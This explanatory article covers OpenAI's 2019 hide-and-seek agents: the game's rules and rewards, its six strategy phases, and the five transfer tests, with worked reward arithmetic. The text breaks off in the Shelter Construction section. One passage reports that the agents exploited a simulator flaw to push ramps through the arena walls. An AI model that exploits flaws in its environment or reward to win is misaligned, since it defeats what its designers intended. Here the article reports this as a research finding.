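# Testing OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents outside the game: what transfer tasks showed at each phase of training

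## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn, and what could be seen by watching them?

In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a virtual arena with boxes and ramps. The agents moved at random at first, but after several hundred million games they were building shelters from boxes, using ramps to climb into shelters and riding around on top of boxes, although the training never rewarded them for touching an object. The team then took copies of the agents from different points in training and gave them five tasks outside the game, which involved counting, remembering places and building. Such tasks are called transfer tests. If the earlier training taught an agent something more widely useful, it should learn the new task faster, or do it better, than an agent that starts from nothing. The results were mixed, which may at first surprise anyone who has seen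 films of the games.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider, Markov and colleagues, 2019) describes both the game and the tests. An "autocurriculum" is a sequence of problems that nobody wrote, in which each team's improvement creates the next problem for the other team.

### The game and its reward

The arena runs in a physics simulator, so agents bump into walls and have to drag boxes to move them. Each game has a new layout with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes (some elongated), and two ramps. The layout also includes fixed walls and rooms, with doorways that vary in number and position.

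An agent can move or turn, grab the nearest object in front of it so that the object moves with it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It can combine these actions at any moment. It sees other agents and objects only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view, but it also has range sensors that measure the distance to obstacles in every direction.

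Each game, or episode, lasts 240 timesteps. The first 96 (40%) are a preparation period, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run away or rearrange objects. No agent receives any reward during this period. After it, each hider receives +1 at every timestep when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

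Hiders get the same reward for staying out of view behind a pile of boxes as behind a wall, so building a fort helps them only if it keeps them hidden. They also share the reward as a team, so they all lose out if one careless hider is seen. This gives them a reason to help each other without the designers having to specify one.

### How the agents learn, and what is inside them

Reinforcement learning trains the policy, a neural network that turns what an agent observes into its next action. After each batch of games, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. A second network, the value function, provides the expected reward. During training, the value function receives the full state of the arena, including hidden objects, while the policy receives only what its agent can perceive. Baker and colleagues found that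 giving the value function the full state was critical to getting through the phases at their scale of training.

The agents train by self-play, which means they play against copies of themselves. Hiders and seekers use the same parameters, but each agent acts on its own observations and keeps its own memory. A checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved at one point in training, therefore contains what both sides had learned by then. For example, a transfer test of a checkpoint from the period of ramp use tests a policy that has learned both to build forts as a hider and to climb ramps as a seeker.

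In outline, the policy first converts each object into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using one set of parameters for all boxes and another for all ramps. An attention layer then adds information about the other objects to each embedding, so a box's embedding can reflect, for example, that it is beside the doorway. This step also excludes objects the agent cannot see. The policy averages the remaining embeddings into a single summary, so it can handle three boxes or nine without any change to its structure. The summary passes into an LSTM, which serves as memory by carrying numbers forward from one timestep to the next. A box that has gone out of view can affect the agent's behaviour only through these numbers. Finally, three separate output layers, or action heads, control moving, grabbing and locking respectively.

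So a policy trained on hide-and-seek could in principle bring to a new task both its way of representing a scene full of objects and its way of acting on that scene.

### Six phases

Baker and colleagues divide the training into six phases, each named after the strategy that appeared in it. The table's totals for ramp use and ramp defence are sums of the intervals they give. They give no figure for surf defence, so the one in the table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

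| Phase | Team with the new strategy | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start |
| Fort building | hiders | about 25 million |
| Ramp use | seekers | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | about 110 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | about 380 million |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 million |

At first the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away, and neither team uses the objects. Then the hiders begin to use the preparation period, while the seekers can't move, to build a shelter around themselves. They push boxes together or against existing walls and lock them in place. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to push a ramp against the shelter, climb it and drop in.

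The hiders respond much faster, within about 10 million episodes. Before they build, they move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Seekers cannot unlock what hiders have locked, and the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so the seekers seem to have lost their only tool.

The researchers thought no further strategies would emerge, and for about 270 million more episodes none did. Then the seekers started to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, walk up the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator allows this because an agent can propel itself while standing on a box it has grabbed. The team called this box surfing. In the last phase, the hiders locked every box before building their shelter, so the seekers could no longer use boxes this way.

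The episode counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach ramp defence, about a fifth more than the 110 million that the intervals add up to. Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games rather than 380 million. Some of this will be rounding and some will be variation between training runs. There is also no exact moment at which a team acquires a strategy, because a new habit spreads through its play gradually. The order of the phases matters far more than the exact counts when comparing one phase with another.

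The sequence of phases depends on how the researchers set up the training. When the layouts varied less, fewer phases appeared, and sometimes the hiders settled on a cruder strategy, such as carrying a box as a movable shield. Batch size, the amount of experience used in each update, also mattered. In OpenAI's post on the project, runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached ramp defence within their allotted episodes. The post's phrase "as many as six" strategies is accurate, because the game produced six under favourable settings.

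### How the researchers recognised the phases

The researchers had three kinds of evidence. The first was video, the source of names like "fort" and "surfing". The second was trajectory traces, drawings of the paths that agents and objects took in sample games from each phase. A trace shows a whole game in one picture, so it is easy to spot a ramp that ended up at the edge of the arena, far from the hiders.

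The third was counting. Over three independent training runs, the team recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, and kept the preparation period separate from the rest of the game. The seekers cannot move during preparation, so the hiders must have moved any box that shifts in that time. When forts appear on video, the movement and locking of boxes during preparation also increase. Ramp defence should likewise show as ramps that hiders move and lock before the seekers are free, and surf defence as a rise in the number of locked boxes. The counts are thus evidence for the phases that doesn't depend on a viewer deciding what is a fort, and they cover far more games than anyone could watch.

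Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told a journalist that the agents played nearly 500 million games within five days, with around 4,000 under way at any time (Benson, *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*). At a minute per game, one person would need about 950 years to watch them all. The clips that the public saw are a tiny selection, chosen by people who already knew what they wanted to illustrate. Choosing clips this way isn't improper, but a clip of a behaviour doesn't show how often it occurs.

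Counts can also show patterns that no single video would. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three 36% more. They offer this as evidence of cooperation. A viewer could hardly tell from a handful of games whether the second hider adds anything on average, even after seeing two hiders each fetch a box and suspecting a division of labour.

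Larger teams of hiders lock more boxes in total, but each hider locks fewer. For every 100 boxes a lone hider locks, a pair locks about 126 (63 each) and a trio about 135 (45 each) over the same number of games. The hiders may get in each other's way, or there may be too few boxes to go round, since a game can have as few as three. Calling the higher totals "cooperation" is an interpretation, because the figures would be much the same whether the hiders followed a shared plan or each just locked any loose box it came across.

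Counts also miss information, as OpenAI acknowledges in its post. For instance, a measure of how far a box moved leaves out the direction. The agents also did things that nobody had thought to count. Benson mentions that they found a flaw in the simulation and got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. In a tally of locked ramps, this would look like a failure to defend, even though the seekers had no ramp left to use.

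### What a viewer can and cannot tell

We can safely draw some conclusions from watching the agents. The seekers use ramps to get over walls in games with random layouts, and the hiders soon change how they treat ramps in a way that defeats the seekers. A memorized sequence of movements would fail when the layout changed, so the policies must be responding to where things are, and to that extent "tool use" is a fair description.

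Watching the agents reveals much less about abilities that the game gives them no occasion to use. Once the hiders have locked the ramps far from the fort, the seekers stop climbing into forts, and a viewer can't tell whether they have forgotten how or just lack the opportunity. Box surfing, which the seekers do later, begins with a walk up a ramp, so either part of the skill survived for 270 million episodes or they learned it again. Watching also reveals little about the knowledge that might lie behind a skill. A hider that returns to a half-finished fort may remember where it is, or may turn around until it sees it. An agent that locks every box may keep some count of them, or may keep locking boxes until it sees no loose ones.

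Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work like the hide-and-seek project aims to reproduce what evolution does when it fits an animal to one niche, or what humans and other higher animals do when they solve a problem they have never met. The six phases of play are compatible with either. In all six, the agents played in the arena where they had trained and for the same reward, so a policy that had learned only how to win there could have produced everything seen on video.

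## Why test the agents outside the game, and how does such a test work?

Finding out whether a policy has learned more than how to win its own game requires testing it outside that game. Such tests also have a practical use, according to OpenAI, because the usual ways of tracking an agent's progress become hard to interpret when agents train against each other, and watching the agents becomes harder as the simulated worlds grow.

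### Why the usual measures fall short

Researchers usually track reinforcement learning by plotting the average reward, which rises as the agent improves. But in hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss. If the hiders stay out of sight for three quarters of the 144 timesteps that count, each hider scores 108 − 36 = 72. If both teams then improve equally, each hider still scores 72, as it would if both teams had stopped learning.

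Researchers can separate these two cases by using ratings to compare a new checkpoint with older ones. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers determines the estimated chance that one beats the other. On the usual chess scale, a 200-point lead means a chance of about 76%. TrueSkill is a more recent rating system.

Elo ratings have well-known weaknesses. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that they are relative, so adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. Elo also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This may not hold in a game of strategies and counterstrategies. Even where it does, the ratings can be misleading. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which agent C usually beats both A and B, A beats only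 B, and Elo still gives A and C the same rating.

OpenAI's own objection is that a rating doesn't distinguish a new skill from an improvement in an old one, which would be true even of a perfect rating system. A seeker's rating may rise because the seeker has learned to climb ramps or because it has become slightly better at chasing, so we can't use the rating alone to determine what the agents have learned.

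Although incomplete, counts of moved and locked objects helped the team recognise the six phases. But OpenAI expects that as environments grow, good counts will become difficult and expensive to design, and progress will become difficult to judge by eye.

It proposes a set of "domain-specific intelligence tests" for abilities that the researchers think agents may eventually acquire. The argument that the tests save effort seems to me the weaker part of the case, since people also have to design them and guess which abilities are worth testing. But the tests have one clear advantage over counts, because their scores don't depend on the strategies of the game. A construction task can compare a hide-and-seek agent from any phase with an agent that has never had an opponent, for which a count of locked ramps would mean little.

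### Watching an agent and changing its situation

Another, more general reason to test agents in new situations is that watching an agent may not show how it makes its choices. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes six small experiments at DeepMind in which researchers could not settle this by watching the agent, but could by intervening, which means changing something to see what follows.

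In one experiment, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to collect a reward pill. The floor is sand when the pill is on the left and grass when it is on the right. Agent A trained only in mazes like this, while agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill. In mazes like agent A's, both agents turn the correct way about 99% of the time, so a viewer can't tell them apart.

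The researchers then switched the pill's position at random, without changing the floor to match. Agent B still found the pill with a probability of 0.996. Agent A had been following the floor, so its probability fell to about chance (0.536 for a pill on the left and 0.473 for a pill on the right).

The arithmetic shows why watching misses this. The probability that an agent turns left when the pill is on the left is an average over the two types of floor:

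- When we only watch, we weight each floor by how often it occurs *together with a pill on the left*. This is always sand, so an agent that goes left on sand and right on grass scores 1.
- When the researcher sets the pill's position independently of the floor, we weight each floor by how often it occurs overall, which is half the time. The same agent scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Another experiment concerns memory. The agent sees a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor and has to turn left or right at the far end according to what it saw. One agent has an LSTM, like the hide-and-seek agents, and the other has no internal memory. Both choose correctly at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory does this by walking along the wall on the side where it will have to turn, so its position indicates the correct choice. When the researchers pushed the agents across to the opposite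 wall, the agent with the LSTM still chose correctly with a probability of 0.996, while the agent without memory did so with a probability of 0.107 or 0.004, depending on the cue.

A half-built fort could act as the same kind of external memory for a hider. A memory test therefore has to be set up so that the agent can't get the answer just by looking at the scene.

Generalisation can also be a matter of degree. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect rewards in the southern part of a room and then put the reward elsewhere. Its success rate was 99% in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. Several tests are better than one, because a researcher who tried only the west would have formed a much better impression of the agent than one who tried only the north.

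These experiments leave the agent as it is and change only its surroundings. The transfer tests also change what earns a reward. A policy trained on hide-and-seek has no information about what a new task rewards, so Baker and colleagues let it continue learning and measured how much its earlier training helped. Both methods will miss abilities that researchers don't think to test. Déletang and colleagues call finding the right hypotheses and experiments the main challenge of their approach.

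### The fine-tuning procedure

Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning, and the training that came before it is pretraining. For four of the five tasks, Baker and colleagues' procedure was as follows:

1. Take a checkpoint from hide-and-seek, including both the policy and the value function.
2. In both networks, reinitialise the final dense layer and the layer normalisation. This means replacing their learned parameters with fresh starting values. Keep the rest as hide-and-seek training left it.
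3. Train the policy on the new task, using that task's own reward.
4. Train the baselines, which are policies without hide-and-seek training, on the same task.
5. Compare how quickly the policies learn and what score they finally reach.

A dense layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of all its inputs. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer to a common average and spread, and then applies a learned adjustment.

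These parts are reset because their outputs are specific to hide-and-seek. The value function learned to predict the reward from hiding and seeking, so its predictions would be wrong from the first timestep of a construction task. The policy's last layer has a similar problem, because it learned to turn the network's internal numbers into actions that work against opponents. The reset discards what these parts learned and keeps the earlier layers.

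The reset also has a drawback. If part of the agent's skill at handling boxes is in the last layer, the reset erases that part before the test begins. I expect what the agent learned about representing the scene to survive better than what it learned about acting in it, because most of the processing of objects happens earlier in the network.

The earlier layers of the network keep learning during the transfer tests, although some summaries of the project say that the researchers trained only the last layer. Even a policy that started with nothing useful might therefore master a task eventually, so the evidence comes from comparing the agents with the baselines. If only the last layer had been trained, it would have had to work with whatever hide-and-seek had left in the rest of the network, and a good score would have been direct evidence that this was useful.

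The choice of which layers to freeze, fine-tune or reset can also affect the results. *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations* (2021) reviews earlier experiments in which freezing layers worked less well than fine-tuning them. In other experiments it covers, resetting the later layers and fine-tuning the earlier ones did slightly better than training from scratch. Training from scratch was often the best option, however, so pretraining does not necessarily help.

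Object counting works differently from the other four tasks. The researchers froze the policy and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the LSTM state, which is the policy's memory. Because the policy's parameters don't change, it can't learn to count during the test. The test therefore measures what information is already in the network, while the other four tasks measure how good a starting point the network is for learning.

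### How to measure the benefit

"Better than the baseline" can mean several things. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, lists four common measures:

| Measure | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Time to threshold | How much training each policy needs to reach a chosen score |
| Asymptotic performance | The scores once learning has levelled off |
| Jumpstart | The scores at the very beginning of the new task |
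| Total reward ratio | All the reward collected up to a fixed stopping point |

Time to threshold and asymptotic performance correspond to learning speed and final score in the transfer tests. The jumpstart is less informative here because a policy with a newly reset last layer will probably act roughly at random at first, however much it learned in hide-and-seek.

These two measures can give different results. A pretrained policy might reach a good score in half the time a policy trained from scratch needs, then level off at the same final score. A researcher who compared only final scores would miss this benefit of pretraining.

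We also have to decide whether to count the pretraining. Suppose a hide-and-seek policy learns a task in 10 million episodes and a new policy needs 15 million. The pretraining saves 5 million episodes, but reaching ramp defence took more than 100 million. The survey calls a comparison that ignores the earlier training "weak transfer" and one that includes it "strong transfer". In this example, training on hide-and-seek would use far more computing time than it saved. But the tests are meant to measure what the agents learned, so it is reasonable to leave the earlier training out of the comparison.

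### The baselines

The simplest baseline is a policy with random initial parameters that trains on the test task alone. Without it, a researcher could credit pretraining with progress that any policy would have made. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022), agents trained from scratch also reached a significant level of performance in the short time allowed for fine-tuning, which the researchers would not have noticed without this baseline. The comparison is still used, for instance in *Kinetix* (2024), which tests agents on simulated physics tasks.

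A policy trained from scratch is a weak baseline, however, because any agent that has spent millions of episodes in the simulator may have learned how boxes slide and where walls tend to be. To find out whether hide-and-seek teaches more than this, we need to compare the agents with a policy that was trained in the same simulator but has never played the game.

Baker and colleagues produced such policies with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring. In count-based exploration, the program counts how often the agent has visited each state of the world, and the reward for being in state S is

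0.1 / √N(S),

where N(S) is the number of visits so far. If we include the current visit in the count, the first visit earns 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01. An agent that spends 100 timesteps in 100 new states earns 10 in total, while one that stays in a single new state for all 100 earns only about 1.86. It therefore pays to keep finding new situations.

The agents' behavior depends heavily on what counts as a "state". In one version, the team included only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so an agent could earn more reward only by moving boxes to new places. In another, they included everything the hide-and-seek agents receive as input, which meant an agent could reach a new state without touching a box, for example by moving to another part of the arena. OpenAI reports that agents trained by exploration moved objects around without apparent direction, and interacted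 with them less meaningfully as the state became more complex.

The other exploration method was random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It uses two networks. One has random parameters that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions improve for observations it has seen often, so a large error suggests that the agent has found something new. The agent receives this error as a reward. Burda and colleagues used this method to beat average human performance on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning.

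The method needs no table of visits, but its rewards are harder to interpret. A count-based reward of 0.01 always means 100 visits. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) explains that the prediction error doesn't correspond to a fixed number of visits, and that how fast it shrinks depends on how the second network learns.

For the transfer tests, OpenAI's post compares hide-and-seek pretraining with count-based pretraining and with training from scratch. Count-based exploration is therefore the more important of the two exploration methods for interpreting the scores.

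### What could we conclude from a result?

If the hide-and-seek policy learns a task faster than a policy trained from scratch, something in the parameters that survived the reset is useful for that task. If it also beats the count-based policy, the game itself probably taught something useful, because experience of moving around among boxes is then a less likely explanation. We still wouldn't know whether the policy had learned to represent objects better or to handle them better, or whether it could do the task before the new training. *Kinetix* includes cases in which pretrained agents failed a task at first and mastered it after fine-tuning, while agents trained from scratch could not do it consistently.

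The same reasoning applies to checkpoints from different phases. If a policy from the ramp-defence phase learns a task faster than one from the fort-building phase, the training between those phases probably added something useful for the task. That may not be ramp defence itself, since the policy was also getting more practice at everything else.

A null result, in which the hide-and-seek policy does no better than the baselines, is much harder to interpret. The policy may never have had the ability being tested, the task may be so easy that every policy soon does it well, or the reset may have removed the useful part of the policy.

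A policy can also lose an ability during the test itself, as *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes. Suppose a pretrained agent can handle both the early and the later part of a new task. At the start of fine-tuning it makes small errors, so it rarely reaches the later part. Meanwhile, training on the early part changes the parameters that the later part depends on, so the agent may have forgotten what to do by the time it gets there. When the researchers added methods for retaining the old abilities, fine-tuning improved in all their environments. A hide-and-seek policy that can place boxes accurately might lose this skill in the same way if it takes a long time to discover that a new task rewards accurate placement.

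If the pretrained policy learned more slowly than one trained from scratch, that would suggest that habits from hide-and-seek interfere with learning the new task. *Kinetix* also found one task on which fine-tuning was slower. But slower learning would not show that the policy lacked the relevant skill. OpenAI's researchers saw their agents move objects precisely enough to build a shelter in the game, yet they report that the agents cannot use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of training.

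## What does each of the five tests ask of an agent?

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* divides the five tests into three of cognition and memory and two of manipulation, which here means moving objects into place.

| Test | What the arena contains | Timesteps | What the test should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 6 boxes and walls that hide them | 120 | Whether the agent keeps track of objects it can no longer see |
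| Lock and Return | 6 connected rooms, 1 box | 120 | Whether it remembers where it started while doing something else |
| Sequential Lock | 3 rooms without doors, 4 boxes, 3 ramps | 120 | Whether it can discover a hidden order, remember the boxes it has visited and use ramps |
| Construction from Blueprint | An open room, 8 cubic boxes, 1 to 4 marked sites | up to 240 | Whether it has any skill or representation that helps it place objects |
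| Shelter Construction | An open room, 3 elongated and 5 cubic boxes, 1 fixed cylinder | 150 | The same, for enclosing an object |

OpenAI describes performance on these tests as a measure of "representation quality or skill". Object Counting can only measure representation, because the agent doesn't have to act. In the other four tests, a good score could come from either representation or skill.

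### How the tests differ from the game

The agent can still move, grab and lock, and it perceives the arena as it does in the game. The biggest change is that it is alone, with no opponents improving alongside it, so scores from different phases of training can be compared directly.

The tests remove the other agents, but the network still needs the inputs it had in the game, so Baker and colleagues add fake inputs for hiders and for the preparation period and set them all to 0. In the game, the preparation input changes as this period runs out, and the hiders do much of their building before the period ends. In a test it never changes, so an agent that had learned to build when the input had certain values would not get that cue.

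The zeros may also affect which role the agent plays. One policy controls both hiders and seekers, so it needs an input that identifies its team. It is unclear from the description of the tests whether this input is among those set to 0. If it is, and 0 means "not a hider", the agent would start the construction tests as a seeker, and seekers don't build forts.

The tests also use different objects from the game. Every game of hide-and-seek has two ramps and at least three elongated boxes. Of the five tests, only Sequential Lock has ramps, and all eight boxes in Construction from Blueprint are cubic. For the other four tests, Baker and colleagues also removed the ramps from the arena in which they trained the exploration baselines. The baselines' training arena was therefore slightly more like those tests than the hide-and-seek arena, which always had ramps.

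### Object Counting

The simulator holds the agent in place while six boxes each move left or right at random until they disappear behind a wall. Long after the last box has disappeared, the probe uses the frozen policy's LSTM state to predict how many went each way.

The probe applies layer normalisation to the LSTM state, then passes it through a dense layer of 64 units. It has seven possible outputs because zero to six boxes may have gone left. The baseline uses the same probe on a policy with random parameters, which are also frozen.

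Seven possible answers might suggest that guessing would be right one time in seven, or 14%. But the answers are not equally likely. If each box is as likely to go left as right, there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sequences of lefts and rights:

| Boxes that go left | Sequences | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 1 each | 1.6% each |
| 1 or 5 | 6 each | 9.4% each |
| 2 or 4 | 15 each | 23.4% each |
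| 3 | 20 | 31.3% |

A probe that always answers "three" is therefore right 31% of the time, even if the LSTM state contains no information about the boxes, so 31% is the baseline for any score.

Partial knowledge raises the score less than one might expect. Suppose the LSTM state reliably records where some of the boxes went and contains nothing about the rest. The best the probe can do is to add the most likely split of the missing boxes:

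| Boxes recorded | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31.3% |
| 2 or 3 | 37.5% |
| 4 or 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% |

A network that follows five boxes perfectly and loses track of the sixth would score only 50%. Accuracy therefore understates how much the network remembers, and a small difference in accuracy between two low-scoring policies could reflect a larger difference in memory.

The closest situation in the game is the preparation period, when a seeker can't move but may see the hiders drag boxes behind a wall if they are in view. But in the game another agent moves the boxes, and the seeker needs to know where the hiders end up. Its reward doesn't depend on knowing that four boxes went left and two went right. Surf defence comes closer to requiring a count, but a hider can do it without counting.

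### Lock and Return

In this test, the agent has to find a box that is out of sight in one of six randomly generated, connected rooms, lock it and go back to where it started. The reward has five parts:

- +5 for locking the box
- −5 for unlocking it
- −5 at the end of the episode if the box is not locked
- +1 for every timestep when the box is locked and the agent is within 0.1 of its starting point
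- half of any decrease in the distance to the current target, which is the box until the agent locks it and the starting point afterwards.

The last part is a shaped reward, which means the agent receives it for progress towards the goal as well as for reaching it. Without it, an agent that starts by moving at random might go through a great many episodes before it happens to lock the box and come back.

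Suppose the agent starts 8 units from the box. It walks up to the box, locks it from 1 unit away, walks 7 units back, and is at its starting point for the last 40 timesteps:

| Part of the episode | Reward |
|---|---|
| Getting from 8 units to 1 unit from the box | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |
| Locking the box | 5 |
| Going 7 units back to the start | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |
| 40 timesteps at the start with the box locked | 40 |
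| Total | 52 |

Most of the score comes from the return. An agent that locks the box and then stays beside it gets 8.5, and one that never moves gets −5. Each timestep saved on the journey adds a point, so a fast agent can score much higher than a slow one even if both remember the starting point perfectly.

The agent also has to return to its starting point accurately. If the agent in the example stopped 0.2 units short, it would lose all 40 points for being at the start and 0.1 of the shaped reward, and finish with 11.9. An agent that remembers roughly where it began can therefore still score low.

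The shaped reward doesn't favour agents that wander. If the agent has to move 3 units further from the box to get through a doorway, it loses 1.5, but it gets this back when it closes the distance again. Only the distances at the start and end of each leg affect the total. The agent also can't earn extra by repeatedly locking and unlocking the box, because each unlocking cancels the reward for one locking.

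However, an agent can easily unlock the box by accident. In the simulator, a locked box unlocks if a nearby agent stops choosing the lock action, so the agent must keep choosing it until it has moved out of range. An agent that stops too early and never returns gets +5, −5 and another −5. Leaving aside the shaped reward, this totals −5, the same as for an agent that never locked the box.

The agent has to remember where it started, because nothing in the arena marks the spot. The policy receives the agent's own position as an input, so it would be enough to store the starting coordinates in the LSTM and compare them with the current ones on the way back. The agent doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it can't find the spot by walking around until the reward rises.

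In the example, the memory has to last for 80 timesteps. Training on hide-and-seek gave the policy only indirect practice at this, because the algorithm traces effects back through only 10 timesteps at a time when it adjusts the LSTM. The LSTM carries its state forward for longer than that, and the policy can learn to use it, but the algorithm doesn't directly work out what the LSTM should have stored 80 timesteps earlier.

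The most similar behaviour in the game is ramp defence, in which a hider locks a ramp at the edge of the play area and then goes back to its fort. But the hider doesn't have to return to an exact spot. The sight of the fort may guide it, and any other hidden place would earn the same reward.

### Sequential Lock

Two walls divide the arena into three rooms without doors. Four boxes lie in random places, and each room has a ramp. The agent has to lock all the boxes in a particular order that it can't observe. If it tries to lock a box too early, the box doesn't lock.

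The agent gets +5 for each box it locks and −5 for each it unlocks. Once all four are locked, it gets +1 at every remaining timestep. As in Lock and Return, it also gets a shaped reward for reducing the distance to the target. Without counting the shaped reward, an agent that has all four boxes locked for the last 30 timesteps scores 20 + 30 = 50, and one that runs out of time after locking three boxes scores 15.

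A failed attempt costs only time, so the agent can find the order by trial and error. If all orders are equally likely, we can work out how many attempts it needs. Consider an agent that remembers every box it has tried. With four boxes left, the correct one is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth that it tries, so it needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 attempts on average. Its earlier failures reveal nothing about which of the remaining boxes comes next, so it then has to start again with three:

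| Boxes left to lock | Average attempts | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 10 |

An agent that can tell which boxes are locked but forgets its failed attempts needs 10 attempts on average, with no upper limit. With four boxes left, each attempt has a one in four chance of success, so the first lock takes four attempts on average. The remaining locks take an average of three, two and one.

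Remembering every failed attempt therefore saves three attempts on average. How much time this saves depends on where the boxes are. A box in the same room may take a few timesteps to reach, while one in another room requires the agent to bring a ramp to the wall and climb over. Each room has a ramp, without which an agent that climbed in would be stuck there. Seven attempts in 120 timesteps leave about 17 for each, including any climbing, so an agent that tries boxes in an inconvenient order may run out of time even if it forgets nothing. Remembering where the boxes are also helps, because the walls hide those in other rooms.

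This test combines several abilities in one score. An agent may do badly because it can't climb, forgets which boxes it has tried, or handles ramps too slowly. Lock and Return is easier to interpret in this respect because its rooms are connected and it has no ramps.

The seekers' ramp use and the hiders' surf defence resemble parts of Sequential Lock. The policy learned them mainly in different roles, while the test requires one agent to climb and lock in the same episode. The required order is also new, because in hide-and-seek an agent can lock any loose box within reach and has no reason to return to one that didn't lock the first time.

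### Construction from Blueprint

Each episode has one to four sites, placed at random without overlapping, and the agent has to put a box on each. It has eight boxes, so it always has at least four to spare.

Hide-and-seek has no construction sites, so the policy has no input for them. Baker and colleagues add a dense layer that turns the positions of each site and its four corners into an embedding, which joins the box embeddings before the attention layer. The new layer starts with random parameters, whether the policy was pretrained on hide-and-seek or by count-based exploration. A pretrained policy may therefore start the test with a useful representation of where the boxes are, but it has to learn from scratch how to interpret the site positions.

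The reward depends on how far each corner of each site is from the corners of the boxes. The simplest approach would be to use the distance to the nearest box corner. Baker and colleagues use a smooth minimum, a weighted average in which near corners count far more than distant ones. For corner i of a site, with dᵢⱼ as its distance from box corner j, it is

dᵢ = Σⱼ dᵢⱼ e^(α dᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(α dᵢⱼ), with α = −1.5.

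The sums run over all 32 corners of the eight boxes. With α = 0, every corner would have the same weight and the result would be the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, the result approaches the true minimum.

Here is an example with only three box corners, at distances of 0.2, 2 and 5:

| Distance | Weight, e^(−1.5 × distance) | Distance × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7408 | 0.1482 |
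| 2 | 0.0498 | 0.0996 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.0028 |
| Sum | 0.7912 | 0.2505 |

The smooth minimum is 0.2505 / 0.7912 ≈ 0.32. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.2 than to the ordinary average of 2.4, because the nearest corner dominates the result.

The printed formula for the reward at each timestep is 0.05 times the average of dᵢ over all the corners of the sites. This must be a misprint, because it would reward the agent for keeping boxes away from the sites. At an average distance of 5 units, an agent would earn 0.25 per timestep, or 60 over all 240 timesteps, while the largest bonus for completing the task is 12. The formula makes sense with a minus sign in front, which turns distance into a penalty.

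The agent earns a bonus of 3 per site once every site has a box within 0.1 of it and every corner of every site has a box corner within 0.1, all at once. The episode then ends. Suppose there are two sites and the agent finishes after 100 timesteps with an average smooth minimum of 1.5. With the minus sign, it loses 0.05 × 1.5 × 100 = 7.5 and gains 6, for a total of −1.5, so a successful agent can score slightly below zero. If it had left the boxes an average of 3 units away for the whole episode, it would have scored −36.

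The smooth minimum leaves a small penalty even when a box is perfectly placed, because the box's other three corners also enter the average. For a box with sides of 1 unit and no others nearby, the smooth minimum at each corner of the site is about 0.39. The agent keeps incurring this penalty at finished sites until it completes the rest, so it has a reason to hurry.

The other side effect is that moving a box closer can make the reward slightly worse. If a site corner has one box corner 3 units away and another 5 units away, the smooth minimum is 3.09. Moving the second box corner to 4 units away raises it to 3.18, because that corner now has more weight but is still further away than the first. Moving the second corner to 3 units away lowers the smooth minimum to 3.

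Fort building is the nearest behaviour in the game, since a hider also drags boxes to chosen places. But a hider can leave a box at an odd angle as long as no seeker can see or get past it. In this test, a centred box with sides of 1 unit would fail if it were turned more than about 8 degrees out of line with its site, because its corners would be more than 0.1 units from the site's corners. The hider also chooses where to build its fort, often beside a wall so that it needs one fewer box, while the test requires the agent to put boxes on sites it didn't choose.

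### Shelter Construction

The last test is closer to what the hiders do in the game. The agent has to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, which is between 1.5 and 2 units across and stands in a random place in an open room. The cylinder is always far enough from the walls for the agent to get boxes all the way round it.

To measure the shelter, the simulator sends 100 rays towards the cylinder from evenly spaced points on the walls of the room. At each timestep, the agent loses 0.001 for every ray that reaches the cylinder. If all 100 rays get through at all 150 timesteps, it scores

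−0.001 × 100 × 150 = −15.

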